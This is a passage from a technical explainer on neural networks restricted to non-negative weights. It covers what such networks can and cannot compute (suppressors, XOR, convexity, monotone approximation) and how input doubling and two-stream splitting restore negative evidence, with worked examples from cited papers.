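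A sparsity penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values restores some of the constraint's effect. Suppose a feature counts against just one of 200 bird species. With signed weights, a single −1 is enough, for a sum of 1. The equivalent non-negative weights are 0 for that species and 1 for the other 199, for a sum of 199. A feature that supports one species needs only a single +1 in either case. With non-negative weights, the penalty therefore penalizes evidence against a class more heavily than evidence for one.

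The other remedy is to base decisions on the raw scores. If a model accepts only classes whose score exceeds a threshold, adding 1 to every score could change the result by pushing all the classes over it. TELL's separate sigmoids work this way. A classifier that abstains when every raw score is low also depends on the scores' actual values, even if it was trained with softmax.

### A useful feature that the constraint removes

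The second limit concerns accuracy. Suppose the target is a signal s. One feature measures the signal with noise, x₁ = s + n, and another measures the noise alone, x₂ = n. The signal and noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The second feature is a suppressor. It is unrelated to the target, but subtracting it from x₁ leaves exactly s, so the weights (1, −1) predict the target perfectly.

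For any weights w₁ and w₂, the prediction contains w₁ times the signal and w₁ + w₂ times the noise. The average squared error is

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ + w₂)².

If neither weight can be negative, raising w₂ above 0 only adds noise, so the best w₂ is 0. The error is then (w₁ − 1)² + w₁², which has a minimum of 0.5 at w₁ = 0.5. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1. The constraint therefore halves the error reduction possible with the two features.

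Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Leaving out the noise, a diabetic patient who ate nothing has a reading of 125, and so does a healthy patient who ate 100 grams. Subtracting 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate from each reading tells them apart. A linear model with non-negative weights must score the healthy patient at least as high as the diabetic one, because their readings are the same and the healthy patient ate more carbohydrate.

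The negative weight is right for prediction because a rich breakfast is another possible explanation for a high reading. But it can easily be misread as meaning that a rich breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe argue that data alone cannot settle which interpretation is correct, and that one needs to know what causes what.

### What either set of weights reveals about the data

The constraint gives the irrelevant feature a weight of zero here, but it does not always do so. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) begins with the same suppressor, in which one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and the other records only the heartbeat. In its next example, two classes of measurements differ only in the first channel, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel a positive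 weight, twice as large as the first channel's. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92.

The general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a suppressor a negative weight if the noise pushes both features in the same direction and a positive weight if it pushes them in opposite directions, assuming the informative feature rises with the signal. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a simple example of the positive case, where x₁ = y − x₂, x₂ is independent of the target y, and the best weights are (1, 1).

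This can happen in an additive-only model. Suppose shade makes a bird's crown look less red in photographs. Let the true redness r and the shade n each run from 0 to 1, and let the measured redness be x₁ = r + 1 − n, which is never negative. With x₂ = n, the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 equals r. Every weight and input is non-negative, yet shade appears in the breakdown of the score as positive evidence for a red-crowned species, even though it has nothing to do with the species and the model adds it to correct the measurement.

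Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose looking at the *activation pattern* instead of the weights. For a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with that output. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The covariances for the two solutions to the first suppressor example are as follows.

| Weights | Error | Output | Covariance with x₁ | Covariance with x₂ |
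|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | s | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5s + 0.5n | 1 | 0.5 |

The signed weights give x₂ as much importance as x₁, while the pattern correctly shows that only x₁ is related to the signal. The non-negative weights suggest that noise plays no part, but half of the output's variance is noise, which is visible in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in an output will show up in its pattern, so the quality of the prediction limits the quality of the pattern.

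Their simulations suggest that restricting the weights is a poor substitute for converting them to patterns. They generated 100 data sets with 64 channels and compared the fitted weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for unrestricted weights, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. After conversion to patterns, it was at least 0.96 in every case. They did not test non-negative weights, but their argument also applies to that restriction. Restricting the weights does not restrict the pattern in the same way, because the pattern also depends on how the features vary together.

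A contribution of 2 adds exactly 2 to the score whether the feature is informative or a suppressor, so an additive-only model is easy to audit as a calculation. But a doctor or ornithologist needs evidence from outside the model before treating the contributions as facts about diseases or birds.

Testing each feature separately against the target avoids suppressors but can miss features that are informative only in combination. For example, if two features are each +1 or −1 at random and the target is their product, neither feature is informative alone, but together they determine the target. Martin and Haufe conclude that we have to consider features together to account fully for their importance, and that doing so requires causal knowledge.

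### Additive models whose terms can fall

Many of the benefits above do not need non-negative weights. A *generalized additive model* has the score

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a function of one feature. A function may rise, fall or do both, as it might for body temperature if both fever and hypothermia raise a patient's risk. In a *neural additive model*, each f is a small neural network. A reader can plot every function separately, and a feature's contribution does not depend on the values of the others.

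Whether a term in these models is ever negative depends partly on the choice of constants. If one function ranges from −1 to 3, the designer can add 1 to it and subtract 1 from β₀, which makes the term non-negative without changing any prediction. An additive-only model excludes any term that falls as its feature rises, and adding a constant does not stop a term from falling.

A simple test separates additivity from non-negativity. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, takes two inputs, swaps one feature between them and compares four outputs. For a model f of two features, the residual is

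Q = f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

In an additive model, every term appears in Q once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so Q is 0. Di Cecco also proved the converse, that a model is additive if Q is 0 for every pair of inputs and every feature. The bird model, with weights of +5 and −4.9, passes this test even though one weight is negative. The ReLU unit described earlier has no negative weights, only two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, but it outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations, so its Q is 0.5 and it fails the test.

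Additivity makes sufficient sets easier to find, but when terms can fall below zero, the feature with the largest contribution may not be the one that guarantees the decision. Suppose a model accepts scores of at least zero, and three features currently contribute 3, 1 and 0.5. If their values changed, these terms could drop to as low as 2.5, −4 and 0. Holding only the first feature fixed does not guarantee acceptance, since the score could fall to 3 − 4 + 0 = −1. Holding only the second fixed does, since the score would be at least 2.5 + 1 + 0 = 3.5, even though the second feature contributes a third as much as the first. In an additive-only model where any feature can drop to zero, a feature's possible loss equals its contribution, so the features with the largest contributions matter most to the guarantee.

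*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an algorithm. It bounds how far each feature's term can fall when the feature changes within a set range, sorts the features by that possible loss, and uses a binary search to find the smallest sufficient set. On credit applicant data, the sets had 3.76 features on average and took about 133 seconds each to find. An older method that discards features one at a time in a fixed order left 12.42 features and took 474 seconds.

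They also tested the usual way of reading these models, plotting each function from sampled points. Explanations based on 1,000 evenly spaced samples per function were much faster to compute, but only 31 percent of them were sufficient on the credit data and 25 percent on a second lending data set. The samples had missed dips in the functions. This cannot happen with a term that never falls as its feature rises, because its lowest value is always at the lowest permitted input.

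Finding those dips is also hard in theory. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz proved that when every feature has a short list of possible values, checking whether a set is sufficient takes polynomial time, which computer scientists count as feasible. For neural additive models with continuous inputs, the same check is coNP-hard, which means no one knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues contrast these models with monotone networks, where sufficiency is easier to certify but the smallest sufficient set is hard to find. An additive-only model is both additive and monotone, so certifying sufficiency and finding the smallest set both take little more than sorting and adding.

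The amount of accuracy lost by making a model additive depends on the data. Di Cecco added the average of Q² to the training loss of a small network that predicted Californian house prices. A weak penalty removed 91 percent of the measured interaction between features and raised the test error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing all of the interaction raised the error more. In a comparison with larger networks, the unrestricted one had an error of 0.282 and the best exactly additive neural model had an error of 0.376. The gap was largely due to the effect of latitude on price, which depends on longitude.

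On smaller data sets, additivity often helped. The best additive model for predicting the strength of concrete, a collection of one-split decision trees, had half the error of the unrestricted network. On two sets of patient records, with 768 and 303 cases, every additive model Di Cecco tried predicted better than the unrestricted network. The terms in all these models could fall as well as rise, so the results don't measure any further loss of accuracy from forbidding negative weights.

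## What a network without negative weights can and cannot compute

As in the additive-only model, raising an input to a non-negative network never lowers the score, however many layers the network has. A non-negative network therefore cannot approximate every continuous function, whereas a large enough ordinary network can.

### Why the score never falls

Take two inputs x and y, where y is at least as large as x in every feature. In that case, y *dominates* x. A unit in the first layer multiplies the features by its weights w₁, w₂, … and adds its bias b, so its totals for the two inputs differ by

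(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b) − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b) = w₁(y₁ − x₁) + w₂(y₂ − x₂) + …

The bias cancels, and every weight and every difference on the right is zero or positive, so the total for y is at least as large as the total for x. A non-decreasing activation function preserves this order, so each of the first layer's outputs is at least as large for y as for x. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the score. The network is therefore a *monotone function*, one whose output never falls when any input rises. The inputs can be negative, since the argument depends only on the differences between x and y.

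Wang and colleagues extend the proof to convolutions, max pooling (which passes on the largest of several values) and skip connections (which carry a layer's output past the next layers). The proof does not cover some popular activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which Sartor and colleagues list as non-monotone. GELU falls to about −0.17 before it rises, so a network that uses it can have a score that falls as an input rises, even if all its weights are positive.

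### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The target is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since (1, 0) dominates (0, 0) and (1, 1) dominates (1, 0), every monotone function F satisfies

F(0, 0) ≤ F(1, 0) ≤ F(1, 1).

An error below 0.5 on every target would require F(1, 0) to be above 0.5 and F(1, 1) to be below it, which is impossible for a non-negative network. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that non-negative networks cannot approximate every continuous function. On these targets, the worst error of a non-negative network is at least as large as that of a model that ignores its inputs and always outputs 0.5.

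A network with a single negative weight can compute XOR. The score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when exactly one is, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are.

Wang and colleagues illustrate XOR with a deer whose food changes with the seasons. Green straight leaves and red curved leaves are toxic, while green curved leaves and red straight leaves are edible. Some decisions that depend on two yes-or-no features don't have this form, although Wang and colleagues say they all do. For example, "both present" and "at least one present" each depend on both features, and a non-negative network can compute either.

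The jellyfish that Wang and colleagues describe have nervous systems with only excitatory connections, yet they swim with slow, weak pulses while feeding and escape with fast, strong ones after a hard knock. Wang and colleagues consider the limited range of behaviors in such systems a plausible reason why brains with inhibition largely replaced them. The theorem is weak evidence for this explanation because it assumes units with a fixed, non-decreasing response, whereas jellyfish adapt by changing the electrical properties of their neurons.

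### Shapes that a class cannot have

Suppose a classifier accepts an input when its score exceeds a threshold. If the features only rise along a path, the score never falls, so the decision can change at most once, from rejection to acceptance. Wang and colleagues derive three geometric limits from this.

If a non-negative network has two features and they are plotted as the axes of a graph, no part of the boundary between the classes can slope upwards. Suppose a species has a crown that is redder than its back. If x₁ is the redness of the crown and x₂ the redness of the back, the right rule is x₁ > x₂. From (0.4, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.7), neither feature decreases, but the rule rejects the first point, accepts the second and rejects the third. With more features, the same problem arises wherever the equation of the boundary gives two features weights of opposite sign. A non-negative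 network therefore cannot compare two measurements, which the blood glucose example also required.

A network without negative weights can't separate two classes when one surrounds the other. For example, healthy patients have a temperature and a pulse within a normal range. As the temperature rises from 35 to 37 to 39 degrees, the right decision changes from ill to healthy and back to ill, but the network's decision can change at most once, so it can't pick out either the healthy patients or the ill ones.

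Finally, a class cannot consist of separate regions. For example, some bird species have a dark form and a pale form. If birds with a dark back and a pale belly, or the reverse, belong to another species, the two species form an XOR pattern, which the network cannot compute. To prove this, assume that each feature can take any value between a minimum and a maximum. Gradually raising every feature of an accepted input to its maximum never lowers the score, so the whole path lies inside the accepted class. All such paths end at the same corner, so the accepted inputs form one connected region. Lowering every feature to its minimum proves the same for the rejected inputs.

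All three limits apply when a classifier compares a single score with a fixed threshold. One way around them is to pick the higher of two scores, which in effect subtracts one from the other.

### What ReLU rules out as well

With ReLU, a non-negative network is also *convex*, meaning that between any two inputs, its output never rises above the straight line joining its values at those inputs. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU keeps it convex because ReLU is convex and non-decreasing.

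The square root is monotone but not convex, and Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, use it as a counterexample. At the inputs 0, 1/4 and 1, its values are 0, 1/2 and 1. Suppose a network's error is never more than c. Convexity limits its score at 1/4 to three quarters of its score at 0 plus one quarter of its score at 1, which is at most

(3/4)c + (1/4)(1 + c) = 1/4 + c.

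But the score there must be at least 1/2 − c, so c is at least 1/8. The straight line x + 1/8 achieves this error between 0 and 1, so the hidden layers do not reduce it. In general, such a network cannot represent diminishing returns. Each further increase in a feature must add at least as much to the score as the previous one, even when the evidence is already very strong.

Convexity also prevents the network from classifying by the rule "both measurements exceed 0.5". The points (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) fail this rule, but their midpoint (0.7, 0.7) passes. The midpoint's score can't exceed the average of the other two scores, so a network that rejects those two points must also reject the midpoint. The network can compute the rule "at least one measurement exceeds 0.5", since ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) is positive exactly when that rule holds.

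This problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no features, because no inputs lie between the corners. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is positive only when both features are present. Any monotone rule on such features can be written as a list of combinations, each enough for acceptance, like the rules that TELL extracts. A network can therefore implement any of these rules by summing one ReLU unit per combination, although the list may be very long.

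A ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot compute every function that is both monotone and convex. The simplest counterexample in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) is the maximum of two inputs. The proof uses the slope of the output with respect to each input. A ReLU unit passes on the slopes it receives when its total is positive and contributes nothing otherwise. With non-negative weights, raising an input can switch units on but never off, so no slope ever falls when an input rises. The maximum violates this because its slope with respect to x₁ is 1 while x₁ is the larger input, but drops to 0 once x₂ rises above x₁.

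Comparing the four corners of the unit square shows how large the error must be. Non-falling slopes mean that raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds at least as much when x₂ is 1 as when x₂ is 0, so

F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) ≥ F(1, 0) − F(0, 0).

In this kind of network, raising one input from 0 to 1 increases the output at least as much when the other input is 1 as when it is 0. In Di Cecco's test, the residual Q can therefore be zero or positive but never negative when a and b are the higher values. The maximum of two inputs is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three corners, so raising one input adds 1 when the other is 0 and nothing when the other is 1. If the network approximates the maximum with errors of at most c, its output must rise by at least 1 − 2c in the first case and at most 2c in the second, so c is at least 1/4. The average of the inputs plus 1/4 achieves this bound.

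Features in such a network can therefore reinforce but not substitute for each other. If two prototypes both detect a red crown, a designer might want the score to use only the stronger match. In a non-negative ReLU network, the second match adds at least as much to the score as it would alone, unless the designer adds a max-pooling layer.

A network without negative weights can also need many more layers. Bakaev and colleagues study a sequence of functions that starts with ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂ + ReLU(x₁)) and continues in the same way up to xₙ. A ReLU network with non-negative weights needs n hidden layers to compute the last function exactly, but two are enough if negative weights are allowed.

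### Approximating every monotone function

With other activation functions, monotonicity is the only remaining limit. A *threshold unit*, for example, outputs 1 if its total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. According to Mikulincer and Reichman's summary, *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks* (Daniëls and Velikova, 2010) shows that d hidden layers of threshold units with positive weights can approximate any continuous monotone function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. A single hidden layer is not always enough. Daniëls and Velikova constructed a monotone function of two inputs that one layer of sigmoid units cannot approximate to within 1/8, however many units it has.

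Their construction needs a hundred hidden layers for a hundred inputs, but Mikulincer and Reichman proved that three hidden layers and a final weighted sum are enough for any number of inputs. They call this a four-layer network because they count the sum as a layer.

They also use three points to show why one hidden layer of threshold units fails. The target is 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). If a unit fires at (1, 1), it also fires at (2, 0) if its first weight is larger, or at (0, 2) if its second weight is larger. The outputs at those two points therefore add up to at least the output at (1, 1). This assumes the final sum has no bias. With a bias of −1, two units that fire when x₁ ≥ 1 and when x₂ ≥ 1 would fit all three points. Adding a fourth point, (0, 0) with a target of 0, makes the argument hold with any bias, because the same reasoning applies to how far each output rises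 above the output at (0, 0).

The construction with three hidden layers fits any finite set of points whose targets are consistent with monotonicity. Suppose the points, sorted by increasing target, are A = (0, 2) with target 0.2, B = (2, 0) with target 0.5 and C = (1, 1) with target 0.9.

1. In the first layer, each unit compares one feature with the value of that feature at one point. For C, the two units fire when x₁ ≥ 1 and when x₂ ≥ 1.
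2. The second layer has one unit per point, which fires when all of that point's first-layer units fire. The input then dominates the point (or equals it).
3. The third layer also has one unit per point. It fires if the second-layer unit for that point, or for any point later in the list, fires.
4. The output adds up the third-layer units, weighted by the steps between successive targets: 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

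| Input | Second-layer units that fire | Third-layer units that fire | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 2) | A | A | 0.2 |
| B = (2, 0) | B | A, B | 0.5 |
| C = (1, 1) | C | A, B, C | 0.9 |
| (2, 1) | B, C | A, B, C | 0.9 |

The last row shows what the third layer is for. The input (2, 1) dominates both B and C, and adding their targets would give 1.4. Sorting the targets makes the steps between them non-negative, so the output weights are non-negative too.

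To approximate a continuous function, Mikulincer and Reichman fit the network to a fine grid of points. Within each grid cell, the function and the network both stay between the values at the cell's lowest and highest corners, so the error is at most the amount the function varies there. For a function of d inputs with slope at most L, the network needs (d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d units to reach an error of ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 units for two inputs and about 12 quadrillion for ten, so the theorem shows that a network exists but not that it is practical to build.

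Requiring non-negative weights unavoidably makes some networks larger. If n points each dominate the one before and have different targets, the first layer needs at least n − 1 threshold units. This is because a first-layer unit that fires at one point also fires at all later ones, so each new point has to switch on at least one more unit. A network with weights of both signs can fit n well-separated points with a total number of units that grows only like √n.

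Mikulincer and Reichman also prove that a network without negative weights can need exponentially more units than an ordinary one, even to compute a monotone function. For some monotone functions of d inputs, an ordinary threshold network needs a number of units polynomial in d, while a non-negative one needs at least e^(d^α), for some positive α, to keep its error below 1/2. Their proof builds on the result that some monotone functions need exponentially more gates in a logic circuit that cannot use negation.

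### Why all-negative weights can do more than all-positive ones

Threshold units have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train them. Sigmoid units have usable slopes but tend to learn slowly in non-negative networks. Sartor and colleagues therefore looked for other activation functions that would work. An activation function *saturates* on a side if it levels off there. ReLU saturates on the left, where it is 0. Its reflection, −ReLU(−z), equals the total input z when z is negative and 0 when z is positive, so it saturates on the right.

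Alternating ReLU with its reflection, −ReLU(−x), can approximate a step. The function ReLU(1 − ReLU(−100x)) is 0 when x is −0.01 or less, 1 when x is zero or more, and a steep ramp in between. Replacing every threshold unit with such a pair would double the three hidden layers to six. Sartor and colleagues proved that three hidden layers and a final sum are still enough if the saturating side alternates from layer to layer. The result covers any non-decreasing activation function that saturates on at least one side. This includes the sigmoid, which saturates on both sides, but not leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope on the left. Whether leaky ReLU can work remains an open question.

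The same theorem leads to a surprising result about networks with only zero or negative weights. Take two successive layers with weights −u and −v, where u and v are not negative. Then

−v · ReLU(−ux + b) = v · [−ReLU(−(ux − b))].

The right-hand side has non-negative weights u and v, with the reflected ReLU between them. In a network with four layers of weights, the same conversion applies to the first two layers and to the last two. The ReLU between these pairs is unchanged, so the activations alternate as the theorem requires. A four-layer ReLU network with non-positive weights can therefore approximate every continuous monotone function, while one with non-negative weights can compute only convex functions.

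A small example is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has two weights of −1. It equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1, whereas a convex function cannot level off after rising. The score still never falls as x increases, because every path from an input to the output contains an even number of negative weights. But the hidden unit is active when x is below 1, so a reader has to interpret it as detecting the absence of something.

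Plain non-positive networks can be hard to train. If the inputs are positive and the biases start at zero, every first-layer unit outputs 0 and no gradient gets through. Sartor and colleagues' experiments therefore use the activation switch described earlier, which lets training choose the saturating side for each connection. As predicted, a non-negative ReLU network failed to learn x + cos x, which is monotone but not convex. A non-negative sigmoid network learned it slowly, and a network with the activation switch learned it faster.

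They also compared methods on five data sets in which the prediction should be monotone in some features. Lower values are better for the two kinds of error.

| Data set | Monotone features | Measure | Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Best other rival | Activation switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records (COMPAS) | 4 of 13 | Accuracy (%) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| Comments on blog posts | 8 of 280 | Root mean squared error | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
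| Loan defaults | 5 of 28 | Accuracy (%) | 65.2 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 3 of 7 | Mean squared error | 10.31 | 7.44 | 7.34 |
| Heart disease | 2 of 13 | Accuracy (%) | 89 | 90 | 94 |

The activation switch matched or beat every rival, but most of its leads over the best one were small. On fuel consumption, for example, the reported spread was 0.46 for the switch and 1.20 for the best rival, far more than the difference between their results. Only the lead on heart disease stands out. The simple non-negative sigmoid network came close on three of the five data sets. These results don't measure how much worse a fully non-negative network would predict, because most features in these data sets could raise or lower the prediction.

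### When a network can separate points in every possible way

Ayinde and Zurada seem to contradict the limits above. Citing Chorowski and Zurada, they write that a network with non-negative weights can implement "any shattering of points" if its biases are suitably negative. Shattering a set of points means being able to separate it into two classes in every possible way. XOR is one way of separating four points, and no non-negative network with a single score can compute it.

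The claim is true of a single score if no point in the set dominates another. In Mikulincer and Reichman's construction, the second-layer unit for a point fires only for inputs that dominate or equal that point. Under this condition, each unit therefore fires for its own point and no other in the set, so the sum of the units for one class separates that class from the rest. With yes-or-no features, a single unit per point is enough. For a point with k features present, weights of 1 on those features and a bias of −(k − 0.5) make the total positive only when all k are present, which shows why the biases need to be negative.

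If one point dominates another, the network can't accept the lower point and reject the higher one, so it can't shatter the set. In XOR, (1, 1) dominates all the other points. The network can shatter (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone, since neither dominates the other.

How often this matters depends on the data. For two random points with d independent, continuous features, the probability that one dominates the other is 2/2^d, which is one half for two features and about 1 in 524,000 for twenty. A non-negative network may therefore fit a training set perfectly if the data has many features. But real features are rarely independent. A handwritten 8 can cover every pixel of a 3, in which case a single score for "3" must be at least as high for the 8 as for the 3. Similarly, a long news story can contain every word of a short one on another topic.

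Ayinde and Zurada's classifiers also end in a softmax layer, which compares several scores. The condition on the points is unnecessary for such a network, because the difference between two monotone scores can rise or fall as an input increases.

### Where monotonicity is the aim

In some applications, designers want the model to be monotone. If two loan applicants differ only in salary, the one who earns more should not receive a worse credit score. Mikulincer and Reichman give house prices, which usually rise with size, and bond ratings as other examples. They point out that training on monotone data doesn't guarantee a monotone network, and that it is difficult to check whether a trained network is monotone. Sartor and colleagues note that adding a loss penalty for scores that fall as an input rises helps mainly near the training examples. Non-negative weights with a non-decreasing activation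 function guarantee monotonicity for every possible input. Designers can reverse the sign of a feature that should lower the credit score, such as existing debt, before training.

In malware detection, monotonicity protects against attackers who pad a malicious program with harmless code or text until a classifier judges it safe. If every feature records something the file contains, and the score never falls when a feature rises, added content cannot lower the score. The protection can fail if padding lowers a feature, as it does with the proportion of suspicious code. Monotonicity also causes false alarms, because evidence of safety, such as a valid signature from a known publisher, cannot lower the score either.

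## Bringing negative evidence back without negative weights

A model can use evidence of safety without negative weights by taking the absence of that evidence as an input. For example, the lack of a valid signature can raise a file's malware score. A model can also add up the evidence for and against separately, then subtract the second total from the first. Both methods let it compute functions that non-negative weights alone rule out, but they also change what a reader has to follow to understand the result.

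### Giving the model x and 1 − x

*Input doubling* adds a feature, 1 − x, for every feature x between 0 and 1. Monotonicity orders the scores of two examples only when one is at least as large as the other in every feature. After doubling, this can't happen for two different examples, because a larger x means a smaller 1 − x, so monotonicity no longer constrains which one scores higher.

XOR, which a non-negative network with a single score cannot otherwise compute, now takes two units:

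ReLU(x₁ + (1 − x₂) − 1) + ReLU((1 − x₁) + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same construction works for any rule on d yes-or-no features. Each input that the model should accept gets its own unit, with weights of 1 on the d copies that equal 1 for that input and a bias of −(d − 1). The unit outputs 1 for its own input and 0 for every other input. Ragno and colleagues also double TELL's inputs, so that its rules can contain "not".

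In a linear model, doubling replaces a negative weight on a feature with a positive weight on its complement and a lower bias. The bird model's −4.9 × head becomes 4.9 × (1 − head) − 4.9. When crown and head are both 0.8, the red crown contributes 4.00, the lack of red on the head contributes 0.98, and the bias of −4.9 brings the score to 0.08, as before. Neither feature now contributes negatively, but the score is still a small difference between large numbers and is just as unstable.

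### Reasons that refer to what is missing

Doubling the inputs also doubles the number of weights in the first layer, and Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018) acknowledge in *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* that this may make training harder. Explanations can also get longer, because if a model has 768 prototypes and detects ten of them in a photograph, the absence of each of the other 758 can be used as evidence.

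Doubling raw pixel inputs with 1 − x doesn't correctly represent which features are absent, because 1 − x is high wherever a pixel is dark, and a dark pixel may be part of a black beak. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with earlier work on handwritten digits, which equated absence with black pixels.

Ordinary networks also rely on absences, through negative weights. Hesse and colleagues say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. They tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They studied the channels in the last layer before the classifier, where each channel is one detector applied across the whole image. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the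 network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activates the channel least. Patches chosen this way would be expected to lower the activation somewhat, but not by more than six times as much as random patches. In the examples they inspected, features of similar breeds often suppressed channels that respond to one dog breed.

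Standard explanation methods mark the pixels that influenced a prediction, so they have nothing to mark when a model relies on an object's absence. In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign case had a colored patch beside it. Penalizing the model for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion raised accuracy on images without patches from 51 to 77 percent. When they put patches beside malignant lesions instead, this model recognized only 17 percent of them, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalizing that too raised the figure to 43 percent. It also raised accuracy on images without patches to 81 percent, the same as for a model trained on unbiased images. A linear model with an input for "no colored patch" would have shown this reliance on the missing patch as a positive weight.

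### What ReLU still rules out

Because 1 − x is an affine function of x, a non-negative ReLU network that takes both as inputs is still convex in x. A weight of a on 1 − x has the same effect as a weight of −a on x and adding a to the bias. Doubling the inputs therefore has the same effect as allowing input weights of either sign, as *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) does. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) explains that input-convex networks often also feed the input directly into later layers, which lets them compute more functions while staying convex.

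Chen, Shi and Zhang use −u as the second copy of an input u. With v = −u, for example, the absolute value of u is v + 2 ReLU(u), which has no negative weights. They want to predict a physical system over many time steps by feeding each prediction into the next. A convex function of a convex function is guaranteed to be convex only if the outer one never decreases, so they need non-negative weights throughout to keep the whole computation convex. They proved that such networks can approximate any convex function of bounded slope on a bounded domain. One such function is the maximum of two inputs, which a non-negative ReLU network without doubling approximates with an error of at least 1/4. With doubling, the maximum is exactly x₂ + ReLU(x₁ + (1 − x₂) − 1).

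A convex score can be high on both sides of a range and low inside it, but not the reverse. Suppose healthy temperatures lie between two extremes. The score ReLU(t − 38) + ReLU(36 − t) is 1 at 35 and 39 degrees and 0 at 37, so it detects illness. No convex score can detect health in the same way, because it cannot be higher at 37 than at both 35 and 39.

This limit comes from ReLU and not from the signs of the weights. Suppose a function f never changes faster than L as any one feature changes. Let v be a second set of inputs, and define

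F(x, v) = f(x) + L × the sum of (xᵢ + vᵢ − 1) over all features.

F never decreases when an input increases, because the added slope of L outweighs any decrease in f. When v = 1 − x, the sum is 0 and F equals f. A network with three hidden layers of threshold units and non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function, including F. Given both x and 1 − x as inputs, it can therefore also approximate f.

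### Splitting a trained network into two streams

The difference of two convex functions need not be convex, which is why Zimmermann and Loho can split any trained ReLU network into two non-negative streams. The method rests on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

Both sides equal a − b when a is larger and 0 otherwise. Let W⁺ hold a layer's positive weights and W⁻ the sizes of its negative weights, so that W = W⁺ − W⁻. Write the layer's inputs as a⁺ − a⁻. The two streams then compute

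z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻

z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻

and pass on max(z⁺, z⁻) in the positive stream and z⁻ in the negative one. A negative weight thus moves a value into the other stream instead of subtracting it. The difference z⁺ − z⁻ is the original total, and by the identity, the difference between the values passed on is the original unit's output. Positive biases go into z⁺, and the sizes of negative ones into z⁻.

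The XOR network from the previous section, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how this works. For the input (1, 1), the first hidden unit has z⁺ = 2 and z⁻ = 0, and passes on 2 and 0. The second has a bias of −1, so z⁺ = 2 and z⁻ = 1, and it passes on 2 and 1. The output weights are 1 and −2, which gives

z⁺ = 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4

z⁻ = 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4.

The output has no ReLU, so the score is 4 − 4 = 0.

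| Input | Positive stream | Negative stream | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Neither stream falls as an input rises. The streams also keep information that ReLU discards. For example, at (0, 0) the second hidden unit is inactive and normally outputs 0, but it passes on 1 in each stream. Zimmermann and Loho expected that using this information would improve explanations.

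### Do the streams give better explanations?

They tested two ways of marking the pixels that contributed to a decision. SplitCAM adapts LayerCAM, which multiplies each activation in a chosen layer by the gradient of the class score. SplitLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the score to the image, dividing the score among each layer's units in proportion to their contributions.

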